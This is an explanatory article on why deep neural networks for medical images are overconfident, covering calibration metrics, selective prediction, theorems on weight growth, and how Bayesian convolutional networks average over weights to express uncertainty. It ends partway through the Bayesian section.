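# Overconfidence in deep classifiers for medical images, and what Bayesian convolutional networks do about it

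## What a diagnostic network's confidence means and how it is tested

A medical image classifier is overconfident when the probability it attaches to its diagnoses is higher than the share of them that turn out to be correct. These classifiers are deep neural networks, which have millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, set by training on images that doctors have already diagnosed. They classify chest X-rays, mammograms, photographs of the retina and slides of tissue, and in some areas their results are comparable to those of clinicians, according to *A Review of Uncertainty Estimation and its Application in Medical Imaging* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2023). An ordinary, or deterministic, network has one fixed value for each weight. A Bayesian convolutional network has a probability distribution for each weight instead, so its prediction averages over many possible networks and comes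 with an estimate of its uncertainty. Measurements that apply to every classifier, Bayesian or not, determine whether that estimate is useful.

### From image to softmax

Most image classifiers in medicine have been convolutional networks. Their input is an image, stored as a grid of brightness values. The first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position it multiplies the filter's weights by the brightness values underneath and adds up the products, so a filter shaped like an edge produces large values wherever the image has such an edge. The next layer does the same to the first layer's output, and after many layers the values reflect larger patterns, such as the outline of a mass. A final layer combines them into one raw score for each possible diagnosis. This score, called a logit, can be any number, positive or negative.

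The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ diagnoses into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The network predicts the diagnosis with the largest $p_k$, and that value is its confidence. A mammogram network with a logit of 2 for "malignant" and 0 for "benign" assigns them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

Softmax scores look like probabilities because the formula makes them positive and makes them sum to one, but it doesn't tie them to how often the network is right. If the logits double from 2 and 0 to 4 and 0, the prediction stays "malignant" while the confidence rises from 0.88 to 0.98, with no new evidence from the image. Training can inflate logits in this way. Standard classifiers also give normalised scores for every input, however little it resembles the training data and even if it fits none of the classes (Gheiji,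 Elyassirad and colleagues, 2026, *UQMIA*, a tutorial on uncertainty in medical imaging). A pneumonia network given an X-ray of a knee will still produce scores for "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" that sum to one.

### Accuracy, ranking and calibration

Accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly. Ranking, which statisticians call discrimination, concerns order: do sick patients get higher scores than healthy ones? The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect separation. Calibration concerns the size of the numbers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if

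$$P(\text{prediction correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

so that out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. Where there are only two outcomes it is often handier to speak of risk: a confidence of 0.95 in "benign" is a 5% risk of cancer.

A network can have high accuracy and AUC and still be poorly calibrated. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, trained a transformer to sort 917 images of single cervical cells into normal and abnormal. They then applied temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number fitted on images held back from training. The method works the same way here as in a convolutional network, since both end in logits and a softmax. Accuracy stayed at 0.9662 and AUC at 0.9907, as they must with two classes, because dividing by a positive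 number cannot change which logit is larger or which image has the higher score. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 5.3 to 2.5 percentage points. The network had been underconfident, and dividing by the fitted number, 0.655, raised its confidence by pushing the logits further apart.

A network's confidence matters because many medical decisions depend on a risk threshold, not just the predicted label. On the BI-RADS scale, which radiologists use to grade mammograms, a finding with less than a 2% chance of cancer leads to another mammogram in six months. The patient guide *Breast Cancer Testing* puts a 2% to 10% chance in category 4A, for which the woman may need a biopsy. A network that gives a 1% risk to women whose real risk is 5% would wrongly place them below the 2% threshold, even if it ranked every woman's risk correctly.

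The threshold also reflects a judgement about harm. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a statistical model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often use a 10% threshold for advanced surgery, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change the AUC, but no woman could then reach 10%, so doctors following the model would not offer the operation even to women at extreme risk who need it.

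Real models show milder versions of the same fault. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of ten-year heart risk on data from two million British patients. Their AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.771 and 0.776, but the first model was well calibrated and the second overestimated risk. At the customary 20% treatment threshold, the first selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and the second selected 206. Someone choosing by AUC alone would have picked the second model and selected nearly twice as many men for treatment.

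### Measuring the gap

Nobody can check calibration on one image, because a single diagnosis is either right or wrong. The usual method is to sort test images into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots the comparison, with confidence along the bottom and accuracy up the side. Perfect calibration lies on the diagonal, and points below it mark overconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. For $n$ images in groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

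$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of images in a group, acc its accuracy and conf its mean confidence. Take 100 images in two groups:

| Images | Mean confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.95 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 40 | 0.70 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

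Accuracy is 77% and ECE is 0.08. Both groups fall below the diagonal, and the surer group is further off.

The Brier score and negative log-likelihood can be calculated without sorting predictions into groups. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, coded 1 for disease and 0 for none. Negative log-likelihood is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the true diagnosis, and it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A cancer that the network had put at 30% risk adds 0.49 to the Brier total and 1.20 to the log-likelihood total; a cancer put at 1% adds 0.98 and 4.61. Both scores are "proper", meaning that no other set of probabilities can score better on average than the true ones. This is an advantage over ECE, which can be zero even for a useless model. If 60% of the images show disease, a program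 that ignores the image and always answers "disease, 60%" is perfectly calibrated, as Lane (2025) notes in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*.

However, both scores also depend on factors other than calibration. Suppose that every image in the example above had exactly its group's mean confidence. The Brier score would be 0.175 and the negative log-likelihood 0.557. Correcting the confidences to 0.85 and 0.65 removes the calibration error, but the Brier score only falls to 0.168 and the negative log-likelihood to 0.513. Most of what remains comes from cases that the network cannot tell apart. The Brier score also depends on prevalence. Predicting the average risk for every patient gives a score of 0.25 when half the patients are ill and about 0.01 when one in a hundred is, so a low Brier score for a rare disease is weak evidence that a network performs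 well.

### What a low ECE can hide

The grouping itself can hide errors. If 34 of the 40 less confident images in the table were right, the network would be overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other, and ECE would be 0.12. If the two groups were then merged, average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.85, and ECE would be zero. Lane notes that ECE also tends to fall as the number of test images grows, even when the model's calibration stays the same, so figures from a small hospital study and a large one are hard to compare. The 2019 paper by Van Calster and McLernon's group mentions a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the disease and 200 without for a precise calibration curve. Each of the five test sets in the Pap smear study had only about 183 images, spread over 15 groups, so the study's ECE values must be quite noisy.

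Rare diseases have little effect on the average. A network that gives a risk of 0.001 where the true rate is 0.01 is wrong by a factor of ten but adds less than one percentage point to the error. Standard ECE also covers only the top-ranked diagnosis, so when a skin network ranks "harmless mole" first, ECE leaves out the probability given to melanoma. Class-wise ECE, described in *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023), measures the gap for each diagnosis separately and then averages the results. This helps only if someone reads the separate figures. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) reports them for a convolutional network that predicts 25 conditions from the chest X-rays of intensive-care patients. The network's average ECE was 9.4 percentage points, and the figures for single conditions ranged from 3.0 to 18.9.

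They also split the error by whether patients had the condition, and found about 55 points among those who did and 6 among those who did not. As written, the formula would flag even a perfect model, so the 55 points do not by themselves show that the model fails on sick patients. If 100 patients each have a true risk of 30% and the model gives each of them 30%, the 30 who turn out to be ill still show a gap of 70 points. A fair test has to group patients by predicted risk, or by something known beforehand such as age or sex.

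Measuring calibration separately for different patient groups can also reveal errors that cancel in the overall figure. If a network gives 0.80 confidence to 100 men and 100 women, and is right for 90 of the men and 70 of the women, its overall ECE is zero even though it is underconfident for men and overconfident for women. For this reason, Van Calster and Collins's group drew separate calibration plots for ADNEX by menopausal status.

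### Two sources of doubt

Calibration is measured over many images, whereas predictive uncertainty applies to a single image and has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the image or its label. A faint shadow on a chest X-ray may be a small tumour or a blood vessel seen end-on, and experienced radiologists may disagree about it. Training on more X-rays of the same kind would not resolve the ambiguity, though a CT scan might. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little relevant training data. A network trained on clean retinal photographs of diabetic eye disease may be given a photograph of a condition that was rare in its training set. The photograph may be sharp and the disease obvious to an eye specialist, but the network has seen too few examples of it. Adding more would reduce the uncertainty.

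In practice the two overlap, since noisy images also make it harder to find good weights, as the 2022 scoping review *Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare* observes. The distinction is still useful because an ordinary network's class probabilities express only aleatoric uncertainty, according to *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, a 2026 review. A single fixed set of weights cannot show how differently another set that fits the training data equally well would classify the same image. Bayesian networks use that disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty.

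### Distribution shift and selective prediction

Epistemic uncertainty matters most under distribution shift, when the images a network sees in use differ from its training images because they come from another hospital, scanner or mix of patients. Shift can spoil a model's calibration while leaving how it ranks patients by risk largely intact. Researchers built ADNEX on data from women recruited between 1999 and 2012. Among 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, it still had an AUC of 0.91, but 23% more cancers occurred than its probabilities implied.

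The most direct use of an uncertainty estimate is selective prediction, in which the model classifies an image only when its uncertainty is low and passes the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of images it classifies. To test this, researchers rank the test images from most to least certain, keep the top 10%, 20% and so on, and plot the accuracy on the kept images against coverage. Many papers plot the error rate instead and call the result a risk-coverage curve. If the model tends to be more uncertain about the images it gets wrong, accuracy rises as coverage falls. If the curve is flat, deferring the uncertain cases works no better than deferring cases at random.

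In the table above, answering only the 60 images with confidence 0.95 gives 85% accuracy at 60% coverage, against 77% at full coverage. The 9 errors among those 60 images are 15% of the answered images and 9% of all images. Some studies prefer to report the second figure, which *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) calls generalised risk. Correcting the confidences from 0.95 and 0.70 to 0.85 and 0.65 would bring ECE to zero but leave the curve unchanged, because the images would stay in the same order.

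So a model can improve on one measure and get worse on the other. When Albzour and Lam averaged the outputs of two networks, ECE was worse than for the better network alone (0.034 against 0.025), but the area under the risk-coverage curve halved. The single network answered 18.3% of the images before its first error, and the pair answered 72.8%. That last comparison is fragile, because each percentage depends on where a single confidently wrong image falls in the confidence ranking. The pair also missed 14 abnormal cells, compared with 10 for the single network, which the curve does not show because it counts all errors equally. Jones and colleagues found that deferral can also treat groups of patients unequally, and *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?* (2026) cites this as a reason to check which patients end up in the review queue.

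Distribution shift is a harder test for a deferral rule, because the confidence cut-off is set on familiar images. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) set a cut-off for retinal photographs with a target of 95% accuracy. The rule worked on test images from the same source, with 94.7% accuracy on the 88% of images it did not defer. On JSIEC, an outside collection, accuracy was 85.0% on the 67% it did not defer. On RFMiD, another outside collection, the rule deferred 41% of the images, and a third of the answers it kept were wrong.

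## Why training one fixed set of weights produces overconfidence

Training adjusts a network's weights to minimise a number called the loss. For classifiers, the loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative log-likelihood from the previous section, calculated on the training images. Because that score is proper, a network that minimised it over every future patient would output true probabilities. But training minimises it over a limited set of images, usually passing over them many times. Much of the overconfidence comes from that difference, and some comes from the network's architecture.

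### Weights that keep growing

Consider a classifier with a single weight $w$ that reads a single number $x$ from each mammogram, such as how dense a lump looks. It gives cancer the probability $1/(1+e^{-wx})$, which is the softmax formula for the two logits $wx$ and 0. The training set has two images, a cancer at $x = 1$ and a benign lump at $x = -1$. Any positive weight classifies both correctly, but the loss differs:

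| Weight | Probability of the correct diagnosis, both training images | Loss | Probability of cancer for a new lump at $x = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.98 |

The three classifiers agree on the diagnosis for every image, so they are equally accurate. The largest weight has the lowest loss, but it rates an ambiguous lump as almost certainly cancer. The two training images don't show how often lumps at 0.5 are malignant. If 70% of them are, the right weight is about 1.7, but training keeps increasing the weight beyond that.

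Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weight in small steps proportional to the slope of the loss. Here the slope has size $1/(1+e^{w})$, which shrinks as the weight $w$ grows but never reaches zero. If the weight starts at zero and the steps are very small, the weight after training time $t$ satisfies $w + e^{w} = t + 1$. It reaches 2 after about 8 units of time, 4 after about 58 and 8 after about 3,000. The weight keeps growing as long as training continues, so the classifier's overconfidence depends on when training stops.

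Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the same happens with any number of weights if the training images are linearly separable, meaning that some weighted sum of their features puts every image on the correct side of zero. After $t$ steps the weights are

$$\mathbf{w}(t) = \hat{\mathbf{w}} \log t + \boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ is a fixed direction, the one whose boundary leaves the widest gap to the nearest training images, and $\boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$ is a remainder that grows far more slowly. The core of the proof is short. If some set of weights separates the data, then moving further in its direction lowers the loss of every image at once. The slope therefore cannot be zero at any finite set of weights. Gradient descent on such a loss must drive the slope to zero, so the weights grow without limit.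 The direction of the weights settles, and with it the diagnoses, while their length and the probabilities keep rising.

Developers hold back validation images from training to monitor progress. The theorem implies that if the limiting direction misclassifies even one of these images, the validation loss must eventually rise at least in proportion to $\log t$, because the wrong score on that image grows along with all the others. Soudry and colleagues showed this in a convolutional network that they trained without regularisation on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training images), the length of the last layer's weights grew from 13.6 to 27.5 and the training error fell from 4% to zero. The validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18.

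The proof covers linear classifiers. It extends to the last layer of a deep network if the features reaching that layer stop changing and are separable, and to any other single layer under similar conditions. The theorem does not cover training every layer at once, so the CIFAR-10 run illustrates the behavior but does not follow from the theorem.

Soudry and colleagues consider the rising validation loss harmless because the network makes fewer mistakes, and they advise developers to use the error rate to decide when to stop training. This is sound if the model is meant to output a diagnosis. If it is meant to output a risk, the advice favours late epochs with worse probabilities, unless someone corrects them afterwards. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) split the validation loss into calibration error and refinement error, which is the loss that remains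 after the best possible correction of the probabilities. In a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, the two reached their minimum at different times, so stopping at the lowest total loss minimised neither. They recommend choosing the epoch with the lowest refinement error and then rescaling the outputs, for instance by temperature scaling.

A network that classifies all its training images correctly with confidence near 1 has an ECE near zero on them, even if it is overconfident on new images. Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, measured ECE on both training and test images in a small network with two hidden layers. With one training method, Muon, ECE fell almost to zero on the training images but stayed high on the test images. The researchers explain this gap by the margin, which is the logit of the true class minus the highest logit among the other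 classes. Training increases the margins of training images, but it does not correct the negative margins of misclassified test images.

### Why ambiguous labels do not stop the growth

Medical images often have ambiguous labels, which can prevent this overconfidence when the same input appears with different labels. Suppose the one-weight classifier had trained on ten lumps at $x = 0.5$, seven malignant and three benign. No weight could fit all ten, and the cross-entropy loss would be lowest at $w = 1.7$, which gives a probability of 0.70, the fraction of those lumps that are malignant.

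A deep network can give those ten lumps different scores. Each mammogram has many pixels and the network has millions of weights, so it can use a speck of noise or a marker at the edge of the film to tell the three benign cases from the seven cancers. The training data are then separable and the weights can grow again, although the lumps are as ambiguous as before.

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, analysed this situation for logistic regression, the linear classifier that also forms the last layer of most networks. Their model has at least as many features as training examples, and the features follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Each label is random, with a probability set by a true weight vector. Even with these noisy labels, the training data are almost surely separable. If gradient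 descent runs to convergence, the loss on new cases is unbounded and the calibration error does not fall towards zero. If it stops at the right moment, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow. Calibration error here is the average squared difference between the predicted and true probability of each case, a stricter test than ECE.

The theorem's guarantee applies to training that stops at the ideal moment, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to find that moment, which depends on the unknown true weights. It does trace the fault to the length of training, because the model and the data are the same in both cases.

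### Depth, width, batch normalisation and weight decay

Guo and colleagues varied one design choice at a time to see which were associated with miscalibration. They used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and mostly tested ResNets, convolutional networks with shortcut connections that make it possible to train very deep networks. ECE rose substantially as they added layers while keeping 64 filters in each, and it also rose as they added filters to a 14-layer network. LeNet-5, a five-layer network from the 1990s, had an ECE of 4.9%, compared with 16.5% for a 110-layer ResNet.

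They then tested two common training techniques. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network using the mean and spread of the current batch of training images, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated at every learning rate they tried. Weight decay adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. In the 110-layer ResNet, calibration kept improving as they increased the penalty well past the amount that gave the best accuracy.

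Weight decay limits the growth of the single weight. If the loss includes a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2$, the weight stops growing when the slope of the penalty, $\lambda w$, equals the slope $1/(1+e^{w})$. The weight stops at 2 when $\lambda$ is 0.06, at 4 when it is 0.0045, and at 8 when it is 0.00004. Reducing $\lambda$ by a factor of 13, from 0.06 to 0.0045, therefore raises the confidence on the ambiguous lump from 0.73 to 0.88. Guo and colleagues report that the best image classifiers of 2015 used ten times less weight decay than their predecessors.

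In one of their training runs, accuracy improved while the predicted probabilities got worse. At epoch 250 they cut the learning rate of a 110-layer ResNet to a tenth, and both the test error and the negative log-likelihood dropped immediately. Over the following epochs the error fell further, from 29% to 27%, but the negative log-likelihood rose steadily. They interpret this as the network gaining accuracy "at the expense of well-modeled probabilities". *Socrates Loss* (2026), which proposes a replacement for cross-entropy, links this to the weight vector, whose length increases sharply at about the time miscalibration begins in networks trained with cross-entropy.

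Guo and colleagues write that they "cannot claim causality". Changing one setting at a time gives stronger evidence than comparing published networks, but adding layers also changes how soon a network fits its training images, and therefore how long its weights keep growing afterwards. The experiments cannot separate these effects, and they used everyday photographs with many classes rather than scans with two or three diagnoses.

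Later work weakens the idea that network size is the cause. In *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) exactly solved a simplified two-layer network with a random first layer and a trained second layer. When they tuned the regularisation for each size, calibration error followed a curve like "double descent", rising to a peak and then falling again as the number of features grew.

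A year later, the same group turned to real networks. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2023) found overconfidence in all eight combinations of network and dataset it tested. On CIFAR-100, going from a 20-layer to a 56-layer ResNet raised ECE from 10.2% to 14%, which agrees with Guo's result on depth. But the most accurate network on those images, RepVGG-A2, had an ECE of 5.3%, while a less accurate one, VGG19, had 19.9%. Lane cites a similar conclusion about newer architectures, that structure matters more for calibration than size.

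### Overconfidence in a small and correct model

Growing weights and memorised noise both require a model flexible enough to fit every training image. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) asked whether size fully explained the overconfidence of one of Guo's networks, which had an average confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 72%. They proved that overconfidence remains when the model is small, the data are plentiful and the form of the model is exactly right.

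Their model is logistic regression with $d$ weights and $n$ training examples. The inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, the labels come from a true logistic model, and the training uses no regularisation. The theorem concerns the limit in which $d$ and $n$ both grow while their ratio stays at a small fixed value. For every predicted probability $p$ between 0.5 and 1,

$$p - P(\text{disease} \mid \text{model predicts } p) \;\approx\; C_p\,\frac{d}{n}, \qquad C_p > 0$$

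The model's confidence exceeds its accuracy at every level of confidence. With ten times as many patients and the same number of features, this gap would be about ten times smaller.

The reason lies in two errors that any estimate from limited data contains. The estimated weight vector $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ differs from the true one, $\mathbf{w}_\star$, in length, and it points in a direction that is off by some angle $\theta$. If the model gives a patient the logit $s$, the patient's true logit is on average a shrunken version of it, with scatter from features that the model weighted wrongly:

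$$\text{true logit} = \frac{\|\mathbf{w}_\star\|}{\|\hat{\mathbf{w}}\|}\cos\theta \cdot s \;+\; \|\mathbf{w}_\star\| \sin\theta \cdot Z$$

where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian random number. Take a true length of 1, an estimated length of 1.2 and a cosine of 0.9. A prediction of 0.90 corresponds to a logit of 2.20, which shrinks to 1.65, and averaging over the scatter gives a true risk of about 0.83. If the length were exactly right and only the direction wrong, the true risk would still be only about 0.87. A single fitted weight vector carries no trace of the doubt about its own direction.

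The consistent lean towards overconfidence appears when the number of features is a noticeable fraction of the number of examples, which Bai and colleagues consider the more realistic case. When the number of features stays fixed while the data grow, as in classical statistics, the remaining gap is about as likely to be negative as positive. In their simulations with 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 examples, the measured gaps closely matched the theorem's predictions.

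Bai and colleagues also went outside the theorem's assumptions by fitting a multi-class version to the raw pixels of 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, with 3,072 features each. It was overconfident both on the true labels and on artificial labels drawn from the fitted model. This is some evidence that the Gaussian assumption is not essential, though it comes from one dataset and a linear classifier. The theorem does not cover regularisation, but they expect it to reduce the error as long as it shortens the weight vector without spoiling its direction.

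Bai and colleagues also found an exception to their result. Whether the model is overconfident or underconfident depends on the curve that turns a logit into a probability. If that curve bends downwards everywhere above zero, as the logistic curve does, the model is overconfident at every level. They constructed another curve that bends upwards just above zero, and a model that used it was underconfident, though in simulations only for predictions between 0.50 and 0.51. Underconfidence cannot occur at every level, because a curve that never exceeds 1 has to bend downwards somewhere. The exception matters for the theory, but ordinary classifiers use the logistic curve or its multi-class version, the softmax.

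### Far from the training images

Nearly all the results so far concern new images that resemble the training images. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a result about images that do not, based on the network's architecture rather than its training. Most convolutional networks contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Every other step up to the logits is linear or piecewise linear, so the network divides the space of possible images into a finite number of regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the pixels.

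Multiplying all the pixels of an image $x$ by a number $\alpha$ that grows without bound moves the image outwards along a straight line. There are finitely many regions and each is convex, so the line cannot keep leaving and re-entering them, and beyond some point it stays in one region. There the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\,v_k \cdot x + a_k$ for fixed $v_k$ and $a_k$, and the gap between the top two logits grows linearly with $\alpha$. If the gap is $0.2\alpha - 1$, the confidence with two classes is 0.73 at $\alpha = 10$, 0.993 at $\alpha = 30$ and 0.9999 at $\alpha = 50$. The theorem holds for almost every starting image, under the mild condition that no two classes have identical $v_k$ in the region. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant, which delays the rise in confidence but cannot prevent it. Averaging over many sets of weights can limit it, as the next section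 explains.

Hein and colleagues' theorem does not cover the moderate changes that a new scanner makes to an image. Pixel values have a fixed range, from black to white, and Hein and colleagues state that the theorem "does not directly apply" to images for that reason. They also measured how much random noise had to be scaled up before a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network and 28.1 for a network that reads house numbers. No scanner produces an image 8 times brighter than white. A different scanner changes the contrast, the sharpness, the texture of the noise and perhaps the position of labels on the film, all within the same range.

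Overconfidence was milder on images that differed only moderately from the training data. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 0.95 on its own test photographs, 0.80 on house numbers and 0.76 on photographs from CIFAR-100. A network that recognised none of the house numbers or CIFAR-100 photographs should have given each of its ten classes a probability of about 0.10. They also raised the network's confidence on noise to almost 1 by searching for small pixel changes that increased it.

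Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, dispute the general picture that networks are overconfident on unfamiliar images. They trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on shifted versions, such as sketches in place of photographs. They measured each shift by training a separate small model to tell the original images from the shifted ones. The further the images had shifted, the closer the predictions came to a constant, roughly the class frequencies in the training set. In the networks they examined, the later layers responded mainly to the few patterns that training images share. An unfamiliar image contains less of those patterns, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's built-in constants dominate the output.

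The two results are compatible, because Hein's theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, while Kang and colleagues' theory covers only inputs of bounded size. A scan from another hospital is closer to the second setting, but the reassurance is limited. Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool the network, and they do not claim to know when the drift occurs. Their only medical dataset, of skin lesions, involved predicting a continuous quantity, not a diagnosis. In medicine, the constant prediction that a network drifts towards may also be a problem. If 99 of every 100 training mammograms show no cancer, a network that drifts towards the class frequencies will assign a 99% probability to "no cancer" for an image it cannot interpret.

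Confidence can also fall less than accuracy. The retinal classifier in the previous section was less confident on unfamiliar photographs, as Kang's account predicts, but many of the answers it kept were still wrong.

### What small medical datasets make worse

Medical image collections often have a few thousand images or fewer. Developers commonly fine-tune a network, which means taking one already trained on a large set of everyday photographs and continuing its training on the medical images. The last layer of a common network such as ResNet-50 takes 2,048 features as input. With 1,000 training images, there are more features than images, so unless the features of some images duplicate those of others, the last layer can separate the images by any labels, including mistaken ones.

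If those features stay fixed, the theorem of Soudry and colleagues applies, and the last layer's weights provably grow for as long as training continues. When developers fine-tune every layer, experiments such as the CIFAR-10 run suggest similar growth but do not prove it. Berta and colleagues cite several studies in which well-calibrated pretrained models lost their calibration during fine-tuning. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) presents the hypothesis that this loss is connected to margins, because fine-tuning on limited data raises confidence faster than it raises the number of correct answers. The fine-tuned networks in Guo and colleagues' study show no simple relation between calibration error and the amount of data. A ResNet-50 had an ECE of 9.2% after training on about 6,000 photographs of birds and 4.3% after about 8,000 of cars, while two deeper networks trained on 1.3 million photographs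 of all kinds had 5.5% and 6.3%.

Rare diseases leave even fewer examples of the class that matters most. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) gives growth in the last layer's weights as a simple explanation of inflated probabilities in deep networks. But its calibration analysis fixes the length of the weight vector, so it does not prove how much of the inflation comes from that growth.

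Bai and colleagues' theorem links overconfidence to sample size most directly, since the gap is proportional to $d/n$, the ratio of weights to training images. For a last layer with 2,048 weights, the ratio is 0.01 with 200,000 images and 0.1 with 20,000. With 2,000 images it is about 1, far outside the range of small ratios for which the formula holds. The theorem also assumes that the features are fixed and Gaussian, but features that a hospital's network has learned from the same images are neither. We can reasonably infer that the network will be more overconfident when trained on fewer patients, but not by how much.

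Hein's theorem does not depend on the number of training images, so a larger dataset would not remove the confidence it describes. Small datasets still matter because images from one hospital and one scanner cover little of the variety that exists, so more of the scans a network is later given will be unfamiliar to it. Neither Hein's limit nor Kang's average determines how confident a particular network will be about those scans, so its confidence has to be measured on medical images.

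## How a Bayesian convolutional network turns weight distributions into uncertainty

Ordinary training produces one set of weights, although many other sets would classify the training images about as well. A Bayesian network works with all of these sets and gives each one a probability, which Bayes' rule defines:

$$P(w \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid w)\,P(w)}{P(D)}$$

Here $w$ stands for all the weights and $D$ for the training images with their diagnoses. The prior, $P(w)$, expresses how plausible a set of weights is before training. The likelihood, $P(D \mid w)$, is the probability that a network with those weights assigns to the correct diagnoses of all the training images. Dividing their product by $P(D)$, which is the same for every set of weights, makes the probabilities add up to one and gives the posterior, $P(w \mid D)$.

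For a new image $x$, every set of weights makes its own prediction, and the network averages the predictions in proportion to the posterior:

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \int P(y \mid x, w)\,P(w \mid D)\,dw$$

The one-weight mammogram classifier from the previous section shows the calculation on a small scale. It had two training images, a cancer at $x = 1$ and a benign lump at $x = -1$. Suppose that only three weights are possible and that the prior favours small ones:

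| Weight | Prior | Likelihood (both diagnoses correct) | Posterior | Probability of cancer at $x = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.776 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.964 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.999 | 0.12 | 0.98 |

The weighted average of the last column is 0.81. Training without a penalty would have pushed the weight to 8 and beyond, and the confidence to 0.98 or more. All three weights classify both images correctly, so the images provide little evidence about which weight is right, and the posterior stays close to the prior. The 0.81 therefore depends heavily on the prior.

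The average has three terms with three candidate weights, but it would have $10^{1000}$ terms for a network with a thousand weights that could each take only ten values. Thiagarajan, Khairnar and Ghosh (2021), in *Explanation and Use of Uncertainty Quantified by Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, used a Bayesian CNN with 1.86 million parameters to find cancer in breast tissue, and many diagnostic networks are far larger. No formula can replace the sum, because the logits depend on the weights in too complicated a way. $P(D)$ requires a sum over the same combinations, so every practical method approximates the posterior.

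### Why averaging lowers confidence

The curve that converts a logit to a probability is nearly flat at the top, so averaging probabilities can give a less confident prediction than averaging logits. Suppose two plausible networks give a mammogram logits of 9 and −1 for cancer. Their average logit is 4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.98. Raising the logit from 4 to 9 increases the probability only to 0.9999, but lowering it to −1 reduces the probability to 0.27, so the two networks' probabilities average 0.63.

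If the logits of the plausible networks follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$, a standard approximation gives the average probability:

$$P(\text{cancer}) \approx \mathrm{logistic}\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{logistic}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probit approximation replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative curve of a Gaussian, which has almost the same shape after rescaling and can be averaged exactly over a Gaussian distribution of logits. It divides the mean logit by √(1 + πσ²/8), where σ² is the variance of the logit, and then applies the logistic function. With a mean of 4 and a variance of 0, the probability is 0.98. With a variance of 25, the divisor is 3.29, so the logit shrinks from 4 to 1.22 and the probability falls to about 0.77.

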